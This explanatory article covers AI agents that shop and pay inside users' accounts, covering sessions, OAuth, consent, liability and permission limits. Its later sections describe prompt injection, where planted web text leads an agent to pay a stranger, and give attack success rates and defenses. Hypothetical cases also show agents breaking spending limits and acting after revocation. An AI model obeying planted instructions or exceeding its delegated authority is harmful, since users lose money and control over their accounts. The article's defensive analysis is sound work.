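# Consent, Accountability and Shared Responsibility When Software Agents Act Inside Users' Accounts

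## How a software agent comes to act inside a person's account

A software agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps and chooses the steps itself. Companies now sell agents, running on large language models, that shop, send email, pay bills and change settings on the web. They do so inside accounts that belong to the user, the person who gives the agent its task. The shop or bank has the user's name on the order. When the order turns out to be a costly mistake, people can disagree about whose act it was and who should bear the loss. The answer depends partly on law and ethics, and partly on the technical details of how the agent got into the account and what the shop or bank could see.

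Agents of this kind reached millions of people in 2026. Meta introduced one called Muse in September, and within a month and a half more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Signing up does not mean that a person has given Muse access to their bank account. OpenAI at first offered its rival product, Dots, only to Pro subscribers, then extended it to the $20-a-month Plus plan on December 2, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

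### Login, session and cookie

A web server receives each request separately, and a bare request does not identify its sender, so users log in to show who they are. The user types a name and password, often followed by a second factor such as a code from a phone. The platform (the shop, bank, mail service or other site where the user holds the account) checks them and sends back a session cookie, a small piece of data that usually contains a long random string. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to every later request to that site. The server looks up the string, finds the matching account and treats the request as the account holder's. This period, called the authenticated session, lasts until the user logs out, the platform cancels it or a time limit runs out, which may take minutes at a bank or weeks at a shop.

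The platform checks the person once, at sign-in, and afterwards mostly checks a cookie, which does not record who is acting in the account or why. Notebookcheck warns in *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes the loop in which a browser agent works. The user states the task once. Software around the language model then converts the current page into a form the model can process, the model returns an action such as a click or text to type, and the software carries out that action in the browser. A new page loads and the loop starts again. If the browser holds a valid session cookie, each click reaches the platform as a request from the user.

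### Working in the user's own browser

The most direct way into a user's account is a browser extension. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* is meant for sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn or Salesforce, where the agent needs the user's signed-in browser. The agent can use sessions that are already open, so the user does not have to share a password or log in again. Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change all data on all websites. OpenAI adds narrower controls, and by default the agent asks the user before it interacts with each new site. Anthropic's equivalent, described in *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, uses Chrome's "debugger" permission to click buttons, type and take screenshots. Its side panel starts in a mode in which the agent works without pausing unless something needs the user's approval.

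Very little changes on the platform's side. Requests still come from the user's browser, with the cookie the platform issued to the user, over the user's home or office connection. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, explain why two of the usual clues to automation fail. Many agents run in Chrome-family browsers, so the text the browser sends to identify itself is generic. An agent on the user's own machine sends its traffic from a residential network, as the user does.

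Some agents run on the user's machine without inheriting the user's logins. *Mind the Web* (2025) distinguishes extensions from agents that open a clean local browser, with none of the user's cookies or saved passwords. The browser in OpenAI's desktop app also keeps its own state, according to the company's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The user has to sign in again there, but the traffic still leaves from the user's own connection.

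### Logging in from a remote browser

An agent can also work in a browser on a computer run by the agent provider, which is the company that offers the agent to the user, whether or not it built the underlying model. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how logging in works. The agent stops when it reaches a login page, and the user types the name, password and any security code into a secure form that sends them straight to the remote browser. The model does not see the name or password, and OpenAI states that it does not store them. The browser stays logged in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears the site's data in the settings. The agent can keep working after the user has switched off their own computer.

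Muse works similarly, but it runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud for each user. Meta keeps users' shared credentials in secure storage there, so the agent can use a password without seeing it (Meta, 2026). Dots can sign in through ChatGPT's own password manager or through 1Password, as Ortiz (2026) notes in *Dots opens up*. These arrangements all protect the password, but they do much less to limit what the agent can do after login, because its session normally has the same access as the user's own.

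Here the platform receives a correct password and perhaps a correct code, then records a new session from an unfamiliar machine, often at an internet address in a data center. This may trigger a fraud filter, but a person's login from a new computer through a corporate network can look much the same. After that, the agent's clicks arrive with a valid cookie.

Agent providers can identify their agents' requests to websites. OpenAI attaches a cryptographic signature to each request from its cloud browser, and a site can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Some sites then allow the agent, while others block it. But the scheme is voluntary, as Wang and colleagues stress, and the signature doesn't show what the user asked for.

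### Holding an access token

The remaining way for an agent to enter an account is through an interface that the platform built for programs, without using a web page or imitating a person at a keyboard. The platform asks the user whether a particular application may use the account. If the user agrees, the platform issues an access token, a digital credential that lets software use part of the account without the password. The agent's software sends this token with each request, so the platform can log which application acted, on whose account, and under what scope, meaning the set of actions, data, amounts and times that the permission covers. For example, Meta lets people choose whether Muse may only read their email or may also send it.

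OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app over the cloud browser when the app can do the job. But a token exists only where the platform has decided to offer one. If a small shop has no interface for outside software, the agent can use only the shop's web pages. A bank may let outside software view an account through its interface but not make payments. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that most US banks have allowed read-only access or are moving toward it, on terms like those that budgeting programs such as Quicken already have.

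One product may use several of these methods. A ChatGPT user describes the result they want, and the software chooses whether to use a connected app, the cloud browser or both. The same task can therefore leave a clear record of a named application in one account and activity that looks like the user's own in another.

### How well platforms can tell

Agents do not act exactly like human users. Wang and colleagues built a test website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum), ran seven agents through it 1,000 times each, and compared them with 546 runs by 56 students. Behavior identified agents much better than the browser's technical traits, which were a poor guide when several agents shared them. Some agents pasted text where people type it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier the team trained on such behavior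 detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, detected one.

Agents are hard to detect partly because many detectors classify every visitor as either human or bot. In a benchmark in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), one detector limited to these two categories labeled 39.1% of real AI agents human. Adding a third category for agents removed the confusion. These results come from controlled tests, and Wang and colleagues expect that later agents may behave more like people. Still, the results suggest that a platform willing to spend money on detection could often tell when software is acting.

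Bank staff and others who spoke to Mills in October 2026 said that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity is user-directed. One executive said it was hard to distinguish an agent that a customer had let in from one that had got in by itself. Mills's article relies largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue" agents on its platforms. Yet the difficulty follows from the way sessions work. The user gives instructions in a conversation with the agent provider, so the bank sees only the resulting clicks and cannot learn from them whether the user wanted what the software did.

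### The parties

An errand that goes wrong can involve the user, the agent provider, the platform and the model developer, which trained the language model. Meta is both agent provider and model developer for Muse, but a smaller provider may rent its model from a developer the user has never dealt with. The bank moves the money, and it is also the platform when the agent works inside the user's online banking. Third parties are everyone else who influences the act or is affected by it, such as the merchant who ships the goods, the colleague who receives an unwanted email and the fraudster who planted a false instruction.

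Ordinary purchases can involve still more companies. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet built by the payments firm Stripe, which generates a single-use card number. Link also provides the protection against damaged or lost goods. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia where thirty experts worked through problems of this sort. They observe that one workflow may combine a model, the software that steers it, outside tools and downstream services, all managed by different parties. When the agent revises its plan, it becomes harder to identify who controlled a given decision. In the experts' view, existing legal duties attach to particular roles and sectors, and those roles fit such a chain badly.

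### Terms that come apart

People who argue about who "allowed" a purchase or who is "responsible" for it often mean different things by those words. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel her newsletter subscriptions, and the agent also deletes a folder of invoices.

Consent is the user's agreement that something may be done, and it is valid only if informed, specific, free and open to withdrawal. The user in this case consented to the cancellations but not to the loss of her invoices. Authorization is permission that a system or a law recognizes, and it may cover more or less than the user meant to consent to. Her mail service carried out the deletion because her session permitted it, so the technical authorization covered more than she had consented to.

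Computer scientists sometimes use "authorization" more strictly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines an authorization as a grant that delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. The paper distinguishes this from the availability of a tool, which shows only what an agent is able to do. By this definition, the agent was able to delete the folder but had no authority to do so. Delegation here means giving an agent the power to act in the user's place within limits.

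Three more terms concern what happens afterwards. Accountability is the duty to explain an act to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. If a regulator can demand to know why the folder vanished and fine the agent provider for its conduct, the provider is accountable to that regulator. Liability is the legal duty to bear or make good a loss, as when a court orders the provider to pay for rebuilding the records. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or being obliged to repair harm, whatever the law says. A manager who knew about the fault and released the agent anyway would deserve blame even if a contract protected the company from every claim. A party can also be liable without deserving blame, since the law can make a careful bank refund a loss it did nothing to cause.

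### Four ways to lose $480

Four invented cases test these terms. Each involves a loss of $480, so the amount cannot explain differences in the answers.

- Case 1 (vague instruction). A user tells the agent to "restock the office coffee." It buys a year's subscription for $480. No stated limit ruled this out. Users typically give a goal and leave the operations to the agent, as Zhou and Zhang observe, and permission for one path to a goal need not cover another.

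- Case 2 (broken limit). The user tells the agent to spend at most $50, and it spends $480. This time the instruction was clear. But it was given to the agent, and unless something carried the limit to the shop or the bank, they received an ordinary order from a logged-in customer.

- Case 3 (hijack). The agent reads a page that contains a prompt injection, text that someone planted there and that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. It pays $480 to a stranger. The payment may come from the user's genuine session, although neither the user nor the agent provider wanted it.

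- Case 4 (late revocation). On Monday the user withdraws the permission. On Tuesday the agent buys something for $480.

Zhou and Zhang point out that delayed operations can outlast the approvals under which an agent prepared them, so Case 4 may not be a plain malfunction. What the user did on Monday also matters. She may have told the agent to stop, used the view in which Dots users can halt a task, cleared the remote browser's cookies, or canceled an access token in the shop's own settings. A message to the agent may never reach the shop, but canceling the token gives the shop its own record that the permission had ended before Tuesday's order arrived.

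## What a user consents to when handing over a task

A user who tells an agent to "restock the office coffee" does not specify how much she is consenting to. She has consented to the goal of having coffee in the office, and probably to a kind of act, buying coffee at a shop where the office has an account. She has not consented to any particular act, such as an order for two kilos of dark roast at $38, because she has not seen one. She may also have consented to a risk, if she knows that the agent could choose badly and lets it go ahead.

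None of these implies the others. A person who wants a toothache to stop has not agreed to every treatment that would stop it. But when something has gone wrong, people can easily assume that a user who asked for coffee also agreed to the particular order the agent placed.

### The conditions of valid consent

The four conditions for consent (informed, specific, free and open to withdrawal) suit cases where one side proposes a particular act and the other accepts or refuses, as when a surgeon describes an operation to a patient. With an agent, the user asks for a result, and the software then works out which acts will produce it.

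*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and AI agents, lists what users should know before they let software act in an account: which software it is, which data it will see, how long the access lasts, what it may do and which actions need separate confirmation. These are all limits, and a user can know them without knowing the steps the agent will take. She can therefore give informed consent to a kind of act, if someone has set limits and told her about them, but not to a step the agent has not yet chosen. The problem grows with the agent's freedom. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, notes that language models let people describe tasks far less specifically than programming did, and that more independent agents make it harder to spell out fully what the user wants.

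Specific consent means that a user can authorize one task without authorizing another. *Delegation Rights* warns that without it, permission for one workflow becomes a general license to act inside the account. "Restock the office coffee" is specific about the goal, so it doesn't authorize reordering printer paper, but it leaves open the brand, the amount, the price and whether to buy once or every month. The ICO also sees a risk that companies will define an agent's purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do.

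Whether the consent is free depends on the alternatives. The user can order the coffee herself instead of using an agent, but permissions often come in bundles. An agent's browser extension may require access to every website, and she has to accept this or do without the extension. Under the ICO's test for explicit consent to handle sensitive data, people have a genuine choice if the service works properly without the data, or if they can choose to share it for more personalization. An all-or-nothing permission would fail a similar test when the errand requires access to only one shop's website.

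*Delegation Rights* argues that users should be able to end the software's authority without closing the account, because delegation that can't be effectively revoked starts to resemble handing the account over. Withdrawing consent is also difficult when an agent acts quickly on an open-ended instruction. It may find a shop, fill a basket and pay within minutes, before a user who would have objected to a subscription has a chance to do so.

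### Whether the user accepted the risk

An instruction that names only a goal therefore gives weak grounds for saying that the user agreed to a particular purchase. Someone who wants the loss to fall on her can argue instead that she agreed to the risk:

1. The user chose to delegate.
2. The user knew that agents make mistakes.
3. Whoever knowingly takes a risk accepts its results.

By this argument, the user accepted the result, whatever it was. If that is right, she accepted a hijacked payment to a stranger just as she accepted a bad coffee order.

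Even a user who wasn't tricked into delegating a task hasn't chosen acts outside the limits she stated. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the law already makes this distinction for human representatives, who can overstep the authorization they were given. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) finds a gap even when the agent keeps to its budget: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." In her example, a user asks for a family vacation for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an airline's counteroffer that drops the checked bags. The user had authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

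The best reply is that the user did hand over judgment, because that is what an agent is for. Wagman concedes that an agent which needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button." A user who leaves the choice of hotel open can hardly complain that the agent chose it. This reply works for matters she really left open, but not for the choice of weekend if she gave dates. The hotel is a less clear case, since few people would think to write down that a beach vacation should be near the beach.

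The second premise, about what the user knew, is weaker than it looks. Most users have probably seen a warning that AI makes mistakes, but they don't learn from it how often an agent exceeds a budget, or by how much. Jenkins and colleagues argue that people cannot make informed decisions about delegation unless they can evaluate an agent's capabilities, limits and risks. They also expect trust to grow gradually, until users have given up a good deal of information and control without noticing. A user's knowledge on her first day may therefore be a poor guide to what she accepted six months later.

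Patients and airline passengers also know little about failure rates, and we don't usually call their consent void. But surgeons have to tell patients about serious risks, and patients rely on that. The agent provider is the party that can measure how its agent fails. If it published how often the agent broke a stated spending limit, a user who went ahead would have knowingly accepted that risk. A general warning that the agent may make mistakes supports only acceptance of ordinary ones, such as a dull roast or an extra bag.

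Premise 3 equates knowing about a danger with agreeing to bear the loss. Pedestrians know that some drivers are careless, but a pedestrian who crosses the road does not give up her claim against a driver who hits her. In the English case *Smith v Baker* (1891), Smith drilled rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew of the danger but kept working, and a stone fell on him. The House of Lords held that his knowledge alone did not amount to accepting the risk.

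A defender of the premise can answer that somebody has to bear the loss, that the user benefits from the time saved, and that if providers covered every mistake, careful users would pay for careless ones through higher prices. This is a fair point about who ought to pay, which won't always be the user, but it is no longer an argument from consent. Wagman wants a rule fixed before anything goes wrong. One candidate she offers would put the loss on whoever could have avoided it with the least effort or expense. She cites the card industry's move to chips, when the party that had not adopted the technology bore certain counterfeit losses. A user can prevent some errors by adding three words to her instruction, but the provider is responsible for making the software obey them.

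### The coffee subscription and the broken limit

In Case 1, the vague instruction, the user left the brand and quantity of coffee open, so she would have had little to complain about if the agent had bought a roast that nobody likes. The agent instead bought a year's subscription for $480. That comes to $40 a month, which may be just what the office spends on coffee, but "restock" ordinarily means to fill the shelf, and a subscription commits the office to deliveries long after the shelf is full. If the account's history showed single purchases of $40, the agent had access to evidence of what she meant. Her consent would reach further if the office had always bought coffee by subscription. On the bare facts, she accepted the risk of an imperfect choice but probably not of a year's commitment. Either side could easily have avoided the loss, the user by naming a price and the provider by making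 the software stop before any recurring payment.

Case 2 is clearer. The user set a limit of $50 and the agent spent $480. The ICO gives nearly the same arrangement as an example of user control, in which a person authorizes purchases up to a certain amount and the agent has to ask before going above it. The user consented to neither the order nor purchases of that size, so the only remaining argument is that she accepted the risk because she knew agents sometimes ignore limits. If such knowledge counted as acceptance, no user could limit anything, because every limit would include implied permission to break it. If the provider had told her plainly that the figure was only a hint to the model and that nothing enforced it, her decision to rely on it would count against her to some extent.

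Showing that she did not consent does not by itself get her money back. Contract law determines whether the shop can hold her to the order.

### How consent fades over a long task

Both coffee cases involve one purchase soon after one instruction, but many tasks run for days and involve several companies. Jenkins and colleagues observe that existing consent mechanisms treat consent as a single event that is over once the service acts. In their example, an agent trying to reserve a table sends the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a reservation, and books at another. The first restaurant still has her address, though she might have preferred to deal only with the second. Canceling or reversing a transaction doesn't necessarily remove information the agent has already shared.

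A user's circumstances can also change after she gives an instruction. Suppose she asks on Monday for any flight to Madrid under $500, and on Thursday her meeting there is cancelled. If the agent books a flight on Friday, the wording of her instruction still covers it, even though her reason for giving it is gone. She had a day to withdraw the instruction, so it seems more reasonable for her to bear the loss than for the user in Case 4, who did withdraw.

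Even if a user withdraws consent promptly, part of the task may continue because the agent has passed it to another agent. For example, a shopping agent might ask a second agent to watch for a discount. If the user stops the first agent on Monday, the second may still buy the item on Tuesday. That purchase is made without her consent, whatever the second agent's software has recorded. Data are harder to call back than instructions because a recipient may already have stored them.

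An agent could also give new consents or enter into contracts in a user's name. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes how this could happen by mistake, because of an attack or in exchange for access to something like a news service. The user would then have a relationship with a company she may never have heard of. The AEPD says organizations should not let agents give consents automatically without some kind of control.

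Agents that retain information between tasks can use it for purposes other than the one the user shared it for. Jenkins and colleagues imagine a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries. Nothing in the schedule seems sensitive, but someone could infer from it when the home is empty. The user agreed to share delivery times and may never have considered that they could reveal this.

Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking for consent again at each step would fail, because cookie banners have taught people to click through such requests. They suggest that an agent should learn what the user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path, though they leave open how large a departure should trigger a question. For sensitive decisions, they would have the user authenticate herself instead of clicking "yes." The AEPD proposes that people should be able to change or withdraw consent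 at any time during a chain of steps, separately for each category of data, use and recipient. Some of the people the ICO consulted want users to share little information at first and more once an agent has proved that it works. Others want agents to have broad access from the start, because context makes them more useful. Sharing little at first fits the conditions of consent better, since the user learns something about the risk before she increases it.

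### People who never agreed

When a user lets an agent read her mailbox, it also reads what other people have written to her, such as messages from her sister, her doctor and a colleague complaining about their manager. On December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU supervisor for a number of global technology companies, noted in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that people who write to such a user are likely to be unaware that an agent may read and process their messages.

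A user can give up her own privacy when she hands a task to an agent, but she cannot consent for the people who write to her. It seems acceptable for an agent to read a single message in order to answer it, since executives have always had assistants who read their mail, and anyone who sends a message takes the chance that the recipient will show it to someone. Those reasons are much weaker when a company can process years of correspondence and use it for its own purposes. Several companies had planned to train AI models on data from private message services, but committed not to after talks with the Data Protection Commission. The regulator called such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users alike, and said that it does not comply with EU law. Its statement deals only with training, so it does not settle when an agent may read a stranger's email just to do its job.

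Either holder of a joint bank account may be able to log in and connect an agent, which then sees the other holder's spending and may spend money that belongs to both. If the $480 in Case 2 came from such an account, the second holder lost money without giving any instruction, and no version of the risk argument applies to them because they took no risk. Jenkins and colleagues think agents that act for several people will need some form of group consent, with a way to negotiate disagreements.

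A user's contacts have even less say in how an agent uses their information. An agent that arranges a dinner may use a friend's phone number, dietary needs and free evenings. The friend might be glad of the invitation, but she has not agreed to this use of her information and has no settings page where she can refuse it.

### What data protection law asks

Data protection law uses "consent" more narrowly than this section has so far, to mean a person's agreement to the use of their personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it define consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of that person's wishes. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, though withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. A user who permits an agent to buy coffee has therefore not, by that alone, consented to everything a company might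 do with her data in the process.

Consent is only one of the grounds on which an organization may use personal data. Asking everyone who writes to the user for consent is hardly practical, so a likelier ground is "legitimate interests." To rely on it, according to the AEPD, the organization must identify its interest clearly, need the data to pursue it, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. An agent that opens one email to find a delivery date is more likely to pass this test than one that copies the whole mailbox. The law also requires organizations to use no more data than the purpose needs. In the AEPD's example, an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on an event's guest list could ask the organizer about that one person instead of downloading the whole list.

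The GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data, such as information about health or religion. Explicit consent is one way to meet them, but the ICO doubts it will work well for agents. People may lack a genuine choice, and complex data flows make it hard to explain what is happening to their information or to remove it after they withdraw consent. An agent may also infer such facts without anyone planning it, for instance by working out an illness from pharmacy receipts.

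Most of these duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. When a company hires an agent as an outside service, the AEPD treats the company as controller and the agent provider as processor. An insurer that receives a patient's data from a clinic's agent is a controller in its own right, just as if a clerk had sent it. If the provider decides to use the data for its own purposes, such as retraining a model, it becomes a controller for that use. In the coffee cases, the controller would normally be the business that runs the office, not the employee who typed the instruction.

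The GDPR's roles are harder to assign when the user is a private person. The regulation does not apply to purely personal or household activities, but it does apply to companies that provide the means for them. The AEPD leaves domestic use out of its guidelines but notes that it may also raise compliance questions. If the user is exempt and the provider is only a processor, people who write to the user have no controller to ask what happened to their emails. That is a good reason to treat the provider as a controller at least for the matters it decides itself, such as what the agent stores and for how long.

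The ICO also considers it essential to identify at least one controller. It thinks that leaving the governance of agents entirely to end users would not suit everyone, because members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills for it. Suppliers should make sure a system suits their customers before selling it, and organizations cannot blame the software for their own failures. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," the ICO's Richard Nevinson said, as quoted in Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on advertising, takes the same position and adds that automation should help companies pass a person's choices, including a withdrawal of consent, along the supply chain.

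These are early views, and the ICO's January report states that it is not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The ICO listed the division of roles between controllers and processors among the new risks from agents. It later asked companies for evidence by November 20 on six themes, including who counts as the controller, according to Rijo (2026), *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

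## How permissions can be limited to the task

In Case 2, the broken limit, only the agent received the user's $50 cap. A limit is more dependable if a separate program checks each request against it and refuses any that exceed it.

The principles for such checks come from computers that many people shared. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight of them. Under least privilege, every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires, which limits the damage that mistakes can do. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. If the designer forgets a case, the system wrongly refuses access, which someone soon notices, whereas wrongly granted access may go unnoticed for years. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access for authority. If it remembers the result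 of an earlier check, it has to update that result when the authority changes.

An agent that buys coffee needs to see the shop's catalog and place an order, but not to change the account's password or read the user's email. What it needs also depends on its plan. It could find out which coffee the office likes by searching a year of emailed receipts, or by opening the shop's list of past orders. The first plan requires access to the mailbox, even though the task doesn't. Zhou and Zhang therefore want least privilege to start when the agent chooses a plan. In their notation, the agent should look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) fall within G, the permissions the user has already granted. If it finds none, it can ask for more.

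### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

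The compiler had worked as written. According to Hardy, it had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using when it wrote a file. "Confused deputy" is now the name for a program that one party leads into misusing authority granted by another.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a digital key that both identifies a particular file and lets its holder write to it. The company would give the compiler a key to the statistics file, and each user would supply a key to the file where the debugging output should go. A user without a key to the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

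An agent in a logged-in browser is an extreme case of the same problem. The compiler had extra access to one directory, whereas a session cookie gives the agent access to nearly everything in the account, whatever led it to make a request. The agent also takes in text from many more people. The user's instruction and the contents of web pages all reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which text to obey. Anthropic points out that any web page, embedded document or advertisement may carry malicious instructions, and a browser agent that follows them can take many kinds of action. Case 3, the hijack, can therefore happen if the model misjudges a single piece of text.

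### How often agents resist hijacking

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. Claude Opus 5 improved more over the previous model, Opus 4.8, on prompt injection than on any other agent safety test Anthropic ran in mid-2026. Attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

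Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for an older model, Opus 4.6, operating a graphical screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. These tests differ from the later ones, so comparing their results does not measure progress exactly.

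Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if real attacks resemble the test. An attacker can plant text on a page that thousands of agents will read. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A user whose agent runs on a different model cannot count on Anthropic's results.

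Some defenses depend less on the model's judgment. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, a system that separates planning a task from processing outside data. Its software tracks where each value came from and checks that history before the agent uses a tool. In Case 3, such a system could detect that the stranger's account number came from a web page rather than the user, and block the payment.

A rule against all outside data would block useful work, because people often pay invoices whose account numbers arrive by email. Zhou and Zhang suggest asking what each source has the authority to decide. Suppose the user tells an agent to send a report to Alice. A trusted directory may supply Alice's address, because the user has already chosen the recipient. But an instruction in a document to copy Bob as well would widen the permission, which a document has no authority to do, however relevant its text.

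Both kinds of defense make a hijack less likely. A narrow permission limits what a successful one can cost.

### The OAuth grant

People who wanted an outside program to use their account once had to give it their password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the drawbacks. The program has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs. The user can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program too. OAuth, short for Open Authorization, is a standard that replaces the shared password with an access token. At a shop that supports it, the coffee errand would go like this:

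1. Request: The agent's software sends the user to the shop's login service with a request that identifies the application and the scope it wants, such as permission to place orders.
2. Consent screen: The user logs in with the shop itself, so the agent provider never receives her password. The shop shows her what the application wants, and she accepts or refuses.
3. Token: If she accepts, the shop sends back a short-lived code. The agent's software exchanges it for an access token, which stands for a particular scope and lifetime.
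4. Use: The software sends the token with each request. The shop checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then carries it out.
5. Expiry: Once the token's lifetime is over, the shop refuses it. The software may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one.

The refresh token can make a permission last for months even if each access token lasts an hour. A user who wants to end the agent's access has to make sure that the shop cancels both tokens.

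OAuth solves the password problem, but its scopes are usually too coarse to limit an agent to one errand. A scope is a short list of words that the platform defines, such as "orders profile history." An agent with the scope "orders" can buy a $38 bag of coffee or a $480 subscription, since both are orders. OAuth in this form would not have prevented Case 1 or Case 2.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that nobody can list in advance every action an agent might take, and that a token's contents stay fixed after the platform issues it, even if circumstances change. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that when developers apply OAuth to agents without modifying it, the agent either reuses the user's own token or gets a broad key that doesn't expire. Both are poor arrangements, and both make it harder to tell afterwards who did what.

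### Adding the amount and the merchant

*RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, extends OAuth to allow much more exact permissions. An ordinary OAuth scope can express a request to read someone's profile, but not a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. The standard adds a structured description called "authorization details" for such requests. In one example, an application asks to pay Merchant A 123.50 euros and gives the merchant's account number and a reference. The platform's authorization server, which issues tokens, shows the user these details and asks for her consent. The server and the service that makes the payment then enforce the details together.

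As a fail-safe default, the server must reject a request that contains a field it doesn't recognize. If an agent's software requests permission to buy coffee with the condition "no subscriptions," a shop's server that doesn't recognize that condition must refuse the request rather than grant the permission and ignore the condition.

If one entry in a permission request lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos," it requests all four combinations. An application that only needs to read contacts and write photos must therefore use two entries. Platforms also define their own fields, so there is no standard way to compare two permissions. For example, "write" may include "read" on one platform but not on another.

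### Naming both the user and the agent

A token can set exact limits on access without showing who is using it. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. With impersonation, the platform can't tell the agent from the user, while with delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names the user as its "subject" and the agent as its "actor." The standard describes how software can exchange one token for another that contains both names. A shop that receives the second token can record which agent placed an order and for which user.

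If the agent passes the job to another agent, the new token can list the first agent as an earlier actor. Under the standard, however, platforms must consider only the user and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. The earlier names may help someone investigate a bad order, but platforms can't use them as a reason to refuse it.

Engineers were still working on longer chains of delegation in 2026. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules, which the existing standard lacks, for preserving and checking the path from one actor to the next. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to make different kinds of token represent delegation between actors consistently. *AI Identity* found no widely used token format with a chain of delegation that a platform could verify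 cryptographically.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would have the user sign the delegation herself. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that websites use to confirm who is logging in, and it has three tokens:

| Token | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the user is, according to the service that checked her login |
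| Agent-ID token | Which agent this is, with optional details such as its capabilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | That this user allows this agent to act for her, within a stated scope and until a stated time |

The delegation token contains references to the other two tokens, so the platform can detect if someone moves it to a different user or agent. It may also include an address where the platform can check whether the user has revoked it. Signed payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases.

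The platform also receives information about the agent's limits, which it would not get from a prompt to the agent. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat that the agent did not use all the information. With information about this limit, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

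With all three tokens, a platform has good evidence that the user gave this agent this permission, but the tokens don't show that the agent understood the task or that nobody hijacked it later.

### Passing a permission on

Attenuation is the rule that an agent can pass on all or part of the permission it received to another agent, but no more. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require platforms to check this at every step. Some of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey use cryptography to stop an agent from passing on more than it received.

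The rule works only if software can tell which of two permissions is smaller. Comparing spending limits of $30 and $50 at the same shop is easy. But a permission to spend $30 at any shop is neither larger nor smaller than one to spend $50 at a particular shop. Ibrahim and Li leave such orderings to the designers of each system, because the orderings depend on the subject.

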